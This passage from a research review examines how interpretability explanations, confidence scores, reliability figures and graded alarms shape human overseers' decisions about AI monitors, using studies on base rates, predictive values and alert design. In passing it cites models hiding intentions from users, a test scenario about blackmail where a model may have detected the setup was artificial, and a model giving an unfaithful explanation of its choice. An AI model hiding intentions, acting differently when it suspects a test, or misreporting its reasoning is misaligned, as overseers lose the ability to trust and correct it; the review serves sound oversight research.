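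The experiment is therefore weak evidence that presenting arguments on both sides is better than presenting a one-sided case, and it is no evidence that showing a trace does harm. An NLA explanation is like the one-sided case because it gives only one reading of an activation. For the sentence about a constructed scenario, a two-sided display could add the alternative that the model was only reacting to artificial-looking text.

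But a model can produce arguments against anything. In one of the paper's examples, the AI had evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, none of which the AI had made. A reader learns nothing from the fact that an objection exists, so an objection to an interpretability output should name something specific that the overseer can look up.

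People's preferences would have been a poor basis for choosing which type of explanation to show. Participants found 83 per cent of one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72 per cent of arguments for and against and 57 per cent of traces, yet only the traces came from the model that had produced the answer. Participants accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful. They judged correctly less often when they found the trace helpful, in 56 per cent of cases compared with 67 per cent.

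### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, put errors into the explanation and asked people whether they noticed, whereas people in the exam experiment judged the answer. Each of the 800 participants saw one item, made up of an image, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). The researchers also varied its tone, using hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral wording, or confident words such as "definitely". Half of the verdicts matched the label in the dataset the situations came from.

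The table gives the share of people who reported an error in the reasoning.

| Reasoning | All verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

A verdict that went against the label made people report more errors in every kind of reasoning, including sound reasoning, but made them only slightly better at telling the flawed from the sound. They reported contradictions 51 points more often than errors in sound reasoning when the verdict matched the label, and 55 points more often when it did not. Disagreeing with a conclusion seems to have made participants more suspicious of the whole text. An overseer who is pleased with a test result may likewise be less critical of the explanation attached to it.

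Confident wording reduced the rate at which people reported errors from 47.0 per cent with neutral wording to 40.5 per cent, while their stated trust in the system stayed the same. The rate with hedged wording, 50.4 per cent, was not clearly different from the neutral rate. Park and colleagues infer that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. That is plausible, but the averages appear to include items with sound reasoning, because people reported errors in about 58 per cent of the flawed items alone. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

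The style of an NLA's explanations comes largely from the warm start, so confident wording is not evidence that a claim is true. This is one reason to consider marking uncertainty in the explanation itself.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, and also the most common in ordinary reasoning from six AI models. Participants overlooked the missing step and also reported high agreement or trust in 27.5 per cent of the items that had one. The figure for contradictions and invented details was about half that. AI models asked to find the same flaws also had difficulty with missing steps. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90 per cent, but the model then also flagged half of the sound reasoning. Overseers would find it even harder to notice when an interpretability output leaves out the important part of a model's processing, because they have no complete account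 to compare it with.

### How an explanation changes the use of confidence

A confidence score may not compensate for a persuasive explanation, because the two interact. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports this interaction in a study of 23 experienced quiz players. In 24 matches, teams gave their own answer to a question, saw two AI systems' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then chose a final answer.

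Teams that chose between the systems by their confidence scores were right only about half the time. Confidence was also a weak predictor of whether a team changed its answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12 per cent more likely to switch when they should. In one round, one system agreed with the players' answer at 95 per cent confidence, while another disagreed at 80 per cent. The players correctly chose the less confident system because its explanation cited the text of the question.

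The players did not always rely on the features that best predicted a correct AI answer. Those were understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, as rated by a language model, while the players' choices were more closely associated with quotations and superficial similarity of wording. Only grounding in the evidence was among the best predictors of both correct answers and the players' choices. This is a problem for NLA explanations, which can include quotations that appear nowhere in the text, like the line about the white jacket. An overseer may take such a confabulated quotation as a sign of careful reading.

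Agreement also strongly influenced teams. When one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5 per cent of 31 cases, compared with 3.9 per cent of all cases in which its first answer was wrong. These findings come from observing play, not from varying the explanations. Gor and colleagues caution that systems with high confidence may also have written better explanations or answered easier questions.

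Explanations can also have no measurable effect on decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of an AI's advice and spent time looking at them, but accepted about as much of the advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The explanations seem to have served as reassurance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the type of explanation did not affect how often people followed wrong advice about factual claims, although one participant described spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

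### From correct answers to faithful explanations

These experiments concern whether an answer is correct or its reasoning sound, and none tests whether people can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. A model can faithfully describe how it reached a wrong answer, and an explanation can help people recognise a right answer without describing how the model reached it. The arguments for and against may have done the latter in the exam experiment.

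The effects of tone, quotations and agreement probably also apply to interpretability outputs, because they concern how people read text. The benefits are less likely to apply, because a high-school graduate can check some steps of a physics solution without being able to solve the problem, whereas an overseer usually cannot check a claim about a model's internal processing. An explanation that would inform a reader about an exam answer may therefore only persuade an overseer. The percentages from the exam experiment don't measure how often this would happen.

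In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) came closer to testing faithfulness. They removed one sentence at a time from two models' written reasoning on simple arithmetic problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked eighty people which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and every participant scored below 50 per cent. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only 40 per cent of the time.

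The test is strict. In one example, the later sentence stated the length of a sprint, and the earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The earlier sentence that gave the length was dispensable because the model could still read the length in the original problem. A reader who picked the sentence giving the length had understood the argument but not the process that generated the text. An overseer who treats written reasoning as a record of which step caused which could make the same mistake.

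The closest test of interpretability outputs used AI models as readers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in open models and edited the prompts to find its causes. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original transcript and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or the features of a sparse autoencoder did not make its predictions more accurate. The result held with two other predictor models and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

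The tools' outputs changed the predictor's answers, but they misled it or missed the relevant information often enough to offset the cases where they helped. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the thing an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but the NLA explanations explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. The predictor had to infer a cause from two things appearing together, and human overseers would be tempted to do the same. Karvonen and colleagues note that tools of the same kind do help auditors find behaviour that researchers planted by training.

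### Imperfect explanations as hypotheses

There is a good case for showing explanations anyway. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should treat a model's explanation of its own decision as an argument to evaluate, not as a report of how the model decided. The explanation is then useful for raising assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives that the reader might have missed. For instance, a medical system could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This is an opinion paper that reports no experiment of its own, and it makes the large concession that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

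*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides some evidence that imperfect explanations are worth having. Across 18 models, models' explanations of their own answers had a normalized simulatability gain of 11 to 37 per cent. They were also more useful than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five AI predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

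These gains don't contradict the lack of any gain from interpretability tools. A model's explanation of its own answer usually includes a reason that a reader can use to make a prediction. An NLA or a list of active features mostly provides topics, and the reader has to work out how they are connected.

How much harm a wrong explanation does depends on whether its reader can test it. A developer with access to the model can test a hypothesis by editing the prompt and running it again. A full investigation with 5 to 15 of these edits cost Karvonen and colleagues one to two dollars, so following a false lead costs little. An overseer who has a few minutes to accept or stop a flagged action cannot run these tests, and so treats the hypothesis as a conclusion.

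The sentence in the Kyle transcript should therefore be shown to an investigator who can rewrite the scenario to look less artificial and check whether the model still refrains from blackmail. The case for showing it to a reviewer who has to decide on the spot is much weaker, and would need a test in which it helped people reject wrong conclusions as well as accept right ones. An explanation attached to an alert should not be trusted merely because it looks informative. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) proposes that anyone who uses a detector's internal features to explain its alerts should also report the cases where they could not build an explanation, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether such reporting improves decisions.

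## Choosing which reliability figure to show

A label of "90% reliable" beside an alert could mean that the tool flags 90% of real problems (its hit rate), that it gives the right verdict on 90% of all cases, flagged or not (its overall success rate), or that 90% of its flags are right (its predictive value). An overseer looking at a flag needs the predictive value. Developers are more likely to have the hit rate, because they can measure it on a test set without knowing how common the problem is in real use.

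### An experiment with three kinds of figure

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested whether which reliability figure people see affects what they do. In a simulated drone mission, 60 university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, and also had to report whether a person appeared in four photographs from the drones. They could see only the tracking display or the photographs at any one time, and each switch took half a second. An automated detector gave a "Danger" alert when it found a person. In each ten-second trial, participants could trust the detector and keep tracking, or switch displays to check the photographs themselves.

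Each participant did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a better one. A person was present in 15 of each 50 trials, a base rate of 30 per cent. The better detector found 14 of the 15 and raised 4 false alarms. Its overall success rate was 90 per cent and its hit rate 93 per cent, but its predictive value, the share of its alerts that were right, was only 78 per cent. The weaker detector had a hit rate of 87 per cent but a predictive value of 54 per cent, because 11 of its 24 alerts were false.

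One group knew the overall success rate. A second knew the predictive values for alerts and for silence. The third knew the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of harmless cases in which the detector stays silent. Before starting, all participants had to calculate their group's figure correctly from an example, so they knew its definition. The table shows how often participants relied on the detector's silence without checking the photographs, and their average total score per trial, out of 15.

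| Figure shown | Reliance, weaker detector | Reliance, better detector | Score, weaker detector | Score, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall success rate | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

People who knew the hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly lower than either of the other groups, whose scores did not clearly differ from each other. The difference in score came from tracking, because people who checked silent cases more often had less time for the joystick. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they followed an alert without checking, how well they detected threats, or how much they trusted the detector, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the effect.

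The scores are better evidence than a match between reliance and the predictive value of silence, which Du and colleagues regard as ideal. They argue that if silence is right 97 per cent of the time, a person needs to check only 3 silent cases in 100, but nobody knows in advance which 3. Without other clues, it makes sense to check either all the silent cases or none, depending on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a miss would do.

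The scores also depend on how the researchers weighted the two jobs. Participants lost at most five points for a missed threat and could earn up to ten for tracking. When overseeing an AI system, missing a problem may do far more harm than making an unnecessary check, so a display that leads people to check silent cases less often is not necessarily an improvement. The experiment is good evidence against showing hit and correct rejection rates alone, at least when people don't know the base rate, which Du and colleagues did not disclose. It is weaker evidence for choosing predictive values over the overall success rate, a choice that matters more when problems are rare.

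### From a hit rate to a predictive value

Bayes' rule converts one figure into the other. Let *h* be the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate. Real problems that the tool flags make up *h* · *b* of all cases, and harmless cases that it flags make up *f* · (1 − *b*). The predictive value is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

predictive value = (*h* · *b*) / (*h* · *b* + *f* · (1 − *b*))

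Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 transcripts of a model's work, the model hid an intention from its user. An interpretability tool reports a hidden intention in 80 per cent of those 20 transcripts and in 4 per cent of the other 980. These numbers are invented, but they don't describe a poor tool. It flags 16 of the 20 transcripts with a hidden intention and about 39 of the 980 without one. An overseer sees about 55 flags, of which 16 are right, so the predictive value is 29 per cent.

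Developers often test a tool on a set in which half the cases are bad, because a realistic set would need thousands of transcripts to include enough bad ones. The table compares the same tool in both settings.

| | In use: 20 of 1,000 are bad | Balanced test: 500 of 1,000 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts flagged | 16 | 400 |
| Good transcripts flagged | about 39 | 20 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
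| Overall success rate | 96% | 88% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 29% | 95% |
| Predictive value of silence | 99.6% | 83% |

An overseer who saw the 95 per cent from the balanced test would expect about 52 of the 55 flags to be right, but only 16 are. The balanced test is a reasonable way to measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate, but its predictive value applies only where half of all cases are bad, so that figure should never appear on a display in deployment.

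The overall success rate can also mislead. It is 96 per cent in use, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 98 per cent, because 980 of the 1,000 transcripts are good. The predictive value of silence, which is the share of unflagged transcripts that are good, also needs to be compared with that 98 per cent. At 99.6 per cent it sounds like a strong assurance, but it is only 1.6 percentage points higher, and the tool fails to flag 4 of the 20 bad transcripts.

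Outside AI oversight, people, including physicians, often mistake a test's hit rate for its predictive value, according to research that von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) review in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Their example is a breast cancer screening test that detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies about 95 per cent of both AI-written and human-written essays. Its predictive value is about 16 per cent if one essay in a hundred is AI-written and 95 per cent if half are.

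A display can spare the overseer this calculation by giving the result as a count, such as "about 16 of every 55 flags like this are right". Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned more accurately with counts than with percentages, but did not test counts themselves. Von Felten and colleagues suggest icon arrays, which show the cases as rows of small symbols.

An overseer can also use the formula to see which improvements to a tool would help most. If the tool caught all 20 bad transcripts but still flagged 4 per cent of the good ones, the predictive value would rise only from 29 to 34 per cent. If it still caught 16 but flagged only 1 per cent of the good ones, the predictive value would rise to 62 per cent. This is a reason to ask for the hit rate at a low, fixed false alarm rate. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports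 this figure for probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and notes that it can matter more than a measure like AUROC when monitoring is costly.

None of these figures measures faithfulness. A tool could flag a bad transcript and describe the wrong intention, and the flag would still count as a hit.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Nobody can count how often a deployed model hides an intention, so reporting a single predictive value would usually be falsely precise. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends reporting predictive value over a plausible range of base rates. Its example is a defence against impersonation in video and voice calls that stops 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1 per cent of legitimate calls. The defence's predictive value is 47.6 per cent when one call in a hundred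 is an attack, 8.3 per cent at one in a thousand and 0.9 per cent at one in ten thousand. AUROC would be the same in all three cases because it does not depend on the base rate.

For the tool in the transcript example, the predictive value is 9 per cent if 0.5 per cent of transcripts are bad and 51 per cent if 5 per cent are. A display could show that between 9 and 51 of every 100 of the tool's flags are right, depending on how common the problem is. This range is wide but still useful, because about half the flags are false even at the top of it, so an overseer should not shut a model down on a flag alone.

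Ho and colleagues add that different kinds of request may need different figures, because attacks are more common in some than in others. Transcripts in which a model could move money or change its own permissions might also have a different base rate from routine ones. An earlier screening step changes the base rate too. If a monitor first selects transcripts of which 10 per cent are bad, the same tool's flags would be right 69 per cent of the time. This assumes the tool's hit and false alarm rates stay the same among the selected transcripts. If artificial-looking text misleads both the monitor and the tool, the tool will raise more false alarms among those transcripts, and 69 per cent will be too high.

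The false alarm rate measured in a test may differ from the rate on ordinary traffic. Ho and colleagues warn that deliberately difficult harmless cases produce more false alarms than ordinary traffic does. Easy harmless cases would produce fewer, making the predictive value look better than it is. Developers should measure the false alarm rate on ordinary transcripts whenever they can get them.

Overseers can also estimate the predictive value directly, without a base rate, by investigating flags and recording how many are right. The estimate will be rough until they have checked many flags. If they confirmed 16 of 55, the true predictive value could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 42 per cent. This method also assumes that an investigation can settle whether a flag was right, and Šekrst and Geld doubt that this is always possible for hidden objectives. Finding the bad transcripts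 the tool missed is much harder, because there are only 4 among about 945 unflagged ones. A check of 100 unflagged transcripts would probably find none of them.

### One overall figure or a figure for each case

A predictive value of 29 per cent is an average over all flags. Some flags may be nearly certain to be correct and others close to worthless, and an overseer who could tell them apart would know which to check first.

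The best-known evidence for case-by-case figures comes from aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft in flight. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also had a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its assessment and how that confidence had changed. Pilots with this display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

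Later experiments have often failed to find such a benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. For about half of the students, each recommendation came with a note that the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 per cent. The notes made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. Students did respond to them, rejecting more of both the right and the wrong advice when the aid was only somewhat confident, but they were no better at telling the two apart.

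A likely explanation is that low confidence was a reason to reject the aid's advice in the icing experiment but not in the vehicle task. In the icing experiment, the aid was right on 89 per cent of trials when its confidence was high but on only 25 per cent when it was low, so pilots could do better by going against low-confidence advice. Some said they always did so, which means they also rejected advice that was right. In the vehicle task, low-confidence advice was still right 60 per cent of the time, so a student with no other information should have followed it, just as with high-confidence advice.

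A figure for each case is therefore most useful when different values would lead the overseer to act differently. If an overseer should investigate whenever the chance of a real problem is above 10 per cent, figures that range from 15 to 60 per cent do not affect whether to investigate, though they could help the overseer decide which cases to investigate first. Sorting flags into a few grades gives some of this information more simply.

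Time pressure may matter too. Students in the 2024 experiment had only one task, whereas graded alarms had helped in earlier experiments where people also had a second task. A confidence figure may add little for people who can examine every case, but an overseer with hundreds of transcripts can't do that and may depend on the figure.

### Confidence that comes from a poor estimate

A case-by-case display can also fail because the estimate behind it is poor. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) had 74 people judge an image classifier's labels for 160 pictures, half of which were labelled wrongly. Three versions showed the classifier's confidence, as a coloured label, a percentage or a bar graph of the five most likely labels, and a fourth omitted it. None of the displays widened the gap between people's trust in right and wrong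 labels. They did not raise overall trust either, though a useful display need not do so when half the labels are wrong. People took about 19 seconds per picture with the bar graph, compared with 16 without confidence information. Half the participants liked the graph best, and only 7 per cent preferred the version without confidence.

The confidence in that study was the probability the classifier gave its own label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) attributes the lack of benefit to this. Its researchers trained a second network to predict whether each label was right, and compared its estimates with the classifier's own probabilities in two rounds of eight people. The classifier was right 80 per cent of the time in both conditions, but with the trained estimate, trust was about 40 per cent higher and team performance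 about 5 per cent better.

This is some support for improving the estimate before working on the display, but it is little evidence about the effect of showing people a number. The classifier's confidence determined the timing of requests for help, and participants saw the figure only after deciding whether to step in. The benefit to the team must therefore have come mostly from better-timed requests. The samples were also very small, and the participants came from the laboratory that built the system.

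For an activation oracle, the better figure to show would be agreement across repeated answers, not the confidence number that the oracle writes.

Figures for single cases also need a correction for the base rate, which is easiest to make with odds. The tool in the transcript example is 20 times as likely to flag a bad transcript as a good one (80 per cent divided by 4 per cent). The odds that a transcript is bad start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to 20 to 49, a probability of 29 per cent, as before. The same correction applies to a confidence score that a developer calibrated on a balanced test. A score of 90 per cent on that test corresponds to about 16 per cent in use, and a score of 50 per cent corresponds to 2 per cent, the base rate. A developer who skips this correction will overstate the chance of a problem in every case.

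### How people respond to a correct figure

People can misuse even a correct figure. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave its confidence that a target was present as 75, 50 or 25 per cent, which matched how often a target was there. The students rightly reported more targets when the confidence was higher, but they also raised more false alarms. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 75 per cent, they reported a target in 81 per cent of the empty images, compared with 57 per cent without the aid.

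Spain and Bliss regard this as a drawback of showing confidence. Some of it is unavoidable, because people who lean towards "yes" when a target is likely will be wrong more often when there is none. The effect of the aid's description is more worrying. Half the students used an aid described as highly advanced, and half used one described as obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid showed 50 per cent confidence, the first group raised false alarms on 68 per cent of images without a target and the second on 58 per cent, although the confidence figure meant the same for both. A well-known developer's name on an interpretability tool could have a similar effect.

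People can make poor use of an overall reliability figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who knew that an AI system had been right about 76 per cent of the time reached only 49.8 per cent accuracy after seeing its answers, up from 37.0 per cent on their own. Many evidently kept their own answers when the system's were more likely to be right. Explaining a figure may not help much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but an explanation of its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they felt they relied on the AI.

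### Describing a tool's limits in advance

Developers could also leave figures off individual outputs and describe a tool's limits when people start using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 members of the British public and an AI system that assessed photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. All participants judged 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Five groups received different introductions to the system. The first saw no examples, the second saw confident predictions, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw both. The fifth also saw both, and learned that a small rotation or blur could greatly change the system's output.

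The group that learned about this weakness trusted individual predictions slightly more than the group with no examples, averaging 0.73 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two groups' introductions differed in more than the warning. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning, and that difference was not statistically significant. The study is weak evidence that describing limits changes trust, and it gives no reason to expect that doing so makes people more cautious.

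The set of cases each person happened to see mattered much more than the introduction. Differences between the five sets explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how closely trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, while the introduction explained about 3 per cent. The match did not improve over the 15 cases.

People can also learn the wrong base rate from experience. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, after telling them that colds were very common and dengue very rare in Europe. Participants used two AI aids, one trained on equal numbers of each disease and one trained mostly on dengue. Both were right in half of the cases shown. With the skewed aid, people chose dengue more often after seeing its advice, and over time they chose it more often even before seeing the advice. When their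 first answer was wrong and the skewed aid's was right, they switched only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent with the balanced aid.

Overseers who practise on a set of transcripts in which half are bad could similarly come to expect hidden intentions everywhere, even if their instructions give the true base rate. But if they practised at the true rate, a session of 100 transcripts would include only about two bad ones. A developer could use a balanced set to teach people what a real problem looks like, then give them a longer run of transcripts at the true rate, with the answers, so they see how often a flag is false.

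## Setting the number of grades and their thresholds

A monitor usually computes a score, such as an estimated probability that a model hid its intention, but a flag shows the overseer only whether that score crossed a threshold. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed showing more of the score through an alarm with several levels, each standing for a different likelihood of a real problem. They tested it on only four people, who were also doing a tracking task. The alarm helped them deal with alerts when the tracking task was hard, but it did not affect how well they tracked.

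### From one threshold to several

In signal detection theory, the scores of harmless cases and of real problems form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks in standard deviations, *d′*, measures how well the monitor separates the two. A binary alarm has one threshold and sounds for every score above it. A graded alarm has more thresholds, which divide the scores into bands. Extra grades show more precisely where a score fell, but they don't move the curves, so the monitor gets no better at separating problems from harmless cases.

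Each grade has its own predictive value, because real problems tend to score higher than harmless cases. Let *h*ᵢ be the share of real problems that score in band *i*, *f*ᵢ the share of harmless cases that do, and *b* the base rate:

predictive value of grade *i* = (*h*ᵢ · *b*) / (*h*ᵢ · *b* + *f*ᵢ · (1 − *b*))

This is the formula for a binary alarm applied to one band at a time. The alarm used in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) is an example. Out of 100 cases, 30 were real problems. With one threshold, the alarm sounded 68 times and was right about 29 times, a predictive value of 43 per cent. Adding a higher threshold split the same 68 alerts into 16 "alarms", about 14 of them right (88 per cent), and 52 "warnings", about 15 of them right (29 per cent). The predictive value across all 68 alerts was still 43 per cent,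 because splitting them doesn't change how many are right.

A problem was present in 29 per cent of cases that received a warning, but the base rate was 30 per cent, so a warning barely changed the chance of a problem. A designer should compare every grade with the base rate as well as with the other grades.

### Three and four stages in a simulated chemical plant

Wiczorek and colleagues gave 44 master's students two tasks in a simulated control room. In the ordering task, they subtracted one three-digit number from another and sent an order for chemicals within 15 seconds. In the alert task, about six containers a minute went through a quality check, and an automatic system showed either a green light or an alert for each one. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to click a repair button, with no other information about the container. They earned 1.5 points for a correct order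 and lost 2 points for repairing a good container or ignoring a faulty one.

Each student used one of three alarm systems. All three were equally sensitive (*d′* = 1.7) and raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, so they differed only in how they divided the alerts. The green light counts as a stage. Before the main test, the students practised on 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, and then learned the true predictive values.

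| System | Alert | Predictive value | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The number of alerts the students acted on did not differ significantly between systems, but they chose better which alerts to act on when the alerts were graded. They made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages and the most with the binary alarm, and the differences in wrong decisions were significant between all systems. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in misses, which are the more dangerous error.

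Within a grade, the students could not tell a true alert from a false one, so they must have acted on both at about the same rate. Given that, the response counts imply roughly 22 needless repairs with the binary alarm, 11 with three stages and 9 with four. The corresponding numbers of ignored faults are about 13, 12 and 9. With only about 15 people per group, a significance test could easily fail to detect a drop of that size in ignored faults. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that grades reduce the number of ignored faults, but it isn't strong enough evidence to rely on them for that.

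Because both errors count equally, a perfect student would repair on any alert that is more likely right than wrong and ignore the rest. With three stages, this policy gives 17 wrong decisions per 68 alerts (2 needless repairs and 15 ignored faults). The fourth stage could not reduce that minimum, since an amber alert was equally likely to be right or wrong. The students did come closer to the minimum with four stages, perhaps because an 18 per cent chance of a fault is easier to dismiss than a 29 per cent chance.

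Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, tested 48 people with three, four and five stages. People made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but five were no better than four. Balaud and Manzey recommend four.

### Extra grades or a stricter threshold

Students with the four-stage alarm acted on every red alert, most amber ones and almost no yellow ones, in effect treating yellow as green. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that these students may have turned the four stages back into two, so that only the middle threshold mattered. If so, a binary alarm set at that threshold should work just as well. It would sound 34 times per 100 containers, and about 23 of those alarms would be correct, a predictive value of 68 per cent.

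Wiczorek and colleagues were still testing this when they published. They cite Merkel and Wiczorek (2012), who found that a stricter threshold made people comply more often with a binary alarm and did not affect the overall number of misses.

An alarm could sound less often without causing more misses if people ignored fewer of its alerts. At the chemical plant, the original binary alarm failed to sound for only about 1 of the 30 faults, but students ignored 30 of its 68 alerts and missed about 13 more faults that way. An alarm at the middle threshold would stay silent on about 7 faults, and those would be the only misses if people acted on all 34 of its alerts.

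Raising the threshold works this way only if it raises the predictive value to a level at which people act on every alarm, and that depends on the base rate. If only 2 per cent of containers were faulty, the alarm set at the middle threshold would be right about 9 per cent of the time, and even the red alerts only about 25 per cent. Hidden intentions are probably rarer in ordinary transcripts than faults were in this plant, so a developer who copied the stricter threshold might get an alarm that misses more cases and that overseers still ignore.

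### Grades that do not separate the cases

Some experiments have found no benefit from a third level. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, asked student pilots to use a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. An imperfect alert helped them. One version was binary, and the other had a middle level for close calls, shown in amber or spoken as "traffic traffic". Twelve pilots used an alert that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. Twelve others used one with a lower threshold, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

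The middle level did not help either group detect conflicts. The first group tracked slightly worse with three levels than with two. In the second group, three levels made the pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult.

The likely reason is how the alerts divided the cases. In the first experiment, the top level was right 81 per cent of the time and the binary alert 78 per cent. In the second, the figures were 71 and 72 per cent. The pilots gained a middle level that was right about half the time, but the top level was right about as often as the binary alert it replaced. In the chemical plant, by contrast, the top level was right twice as often as the binary alert. The pilots could also look at the traffic themselves, so they depended less on the alert.

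In the same experiments, pilots were much better at spotting conflicts with the lower threshold (a *d′* of 3.38 compared with 1.89), and they tracked better too. This seems to contradict the case for a stricter threshold, but the lower threshold reduced the binary alert's predictive value only from 78 to 72 per cent, still high enough for people to take an alert seriously. Wickens and Colcombe advise against extending the result to systems that watch for very rare events, where predictive values can fall well below 50 per cent. They also could not fully explain why the improvement was so large.

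Swanson's (2010) master's thesis, *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, reviews the conflicting results and suggests that they depend partly on how far apart the thresholds are. Swanson tested this with a visual search for abnormal "cells". A binary aid gave a verdict every time and was right 84 per cent of the time. Three graded aids were equally sensitive but could also answer "uncertain". Widening the uncertain band made the remaining verdicts more accurate (90, 94 and 96 per cent) but less frequent. People tended to do better with the graded aids than with the binary one, but the difference was not conclusive. Swanson also describes a baggage-screening experiment in which people were more willing to use a graded aid that gave verdicts often than an equally sensitive one that rarely did, so a top grade that is almost always right may go unused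 if it rarely appears.

Grades seem most useful when a plain alarm would usually be wrong. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, had 40 students watch for engine faults during a simulated flight, with alarms that were right either 10 or 90 per cent of the time. Grades made the students' decisions more accurate, especially when faults were rare. That condition is the closest in these experiments to an overseer's situation.

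### Matching, and acting on all or nothing

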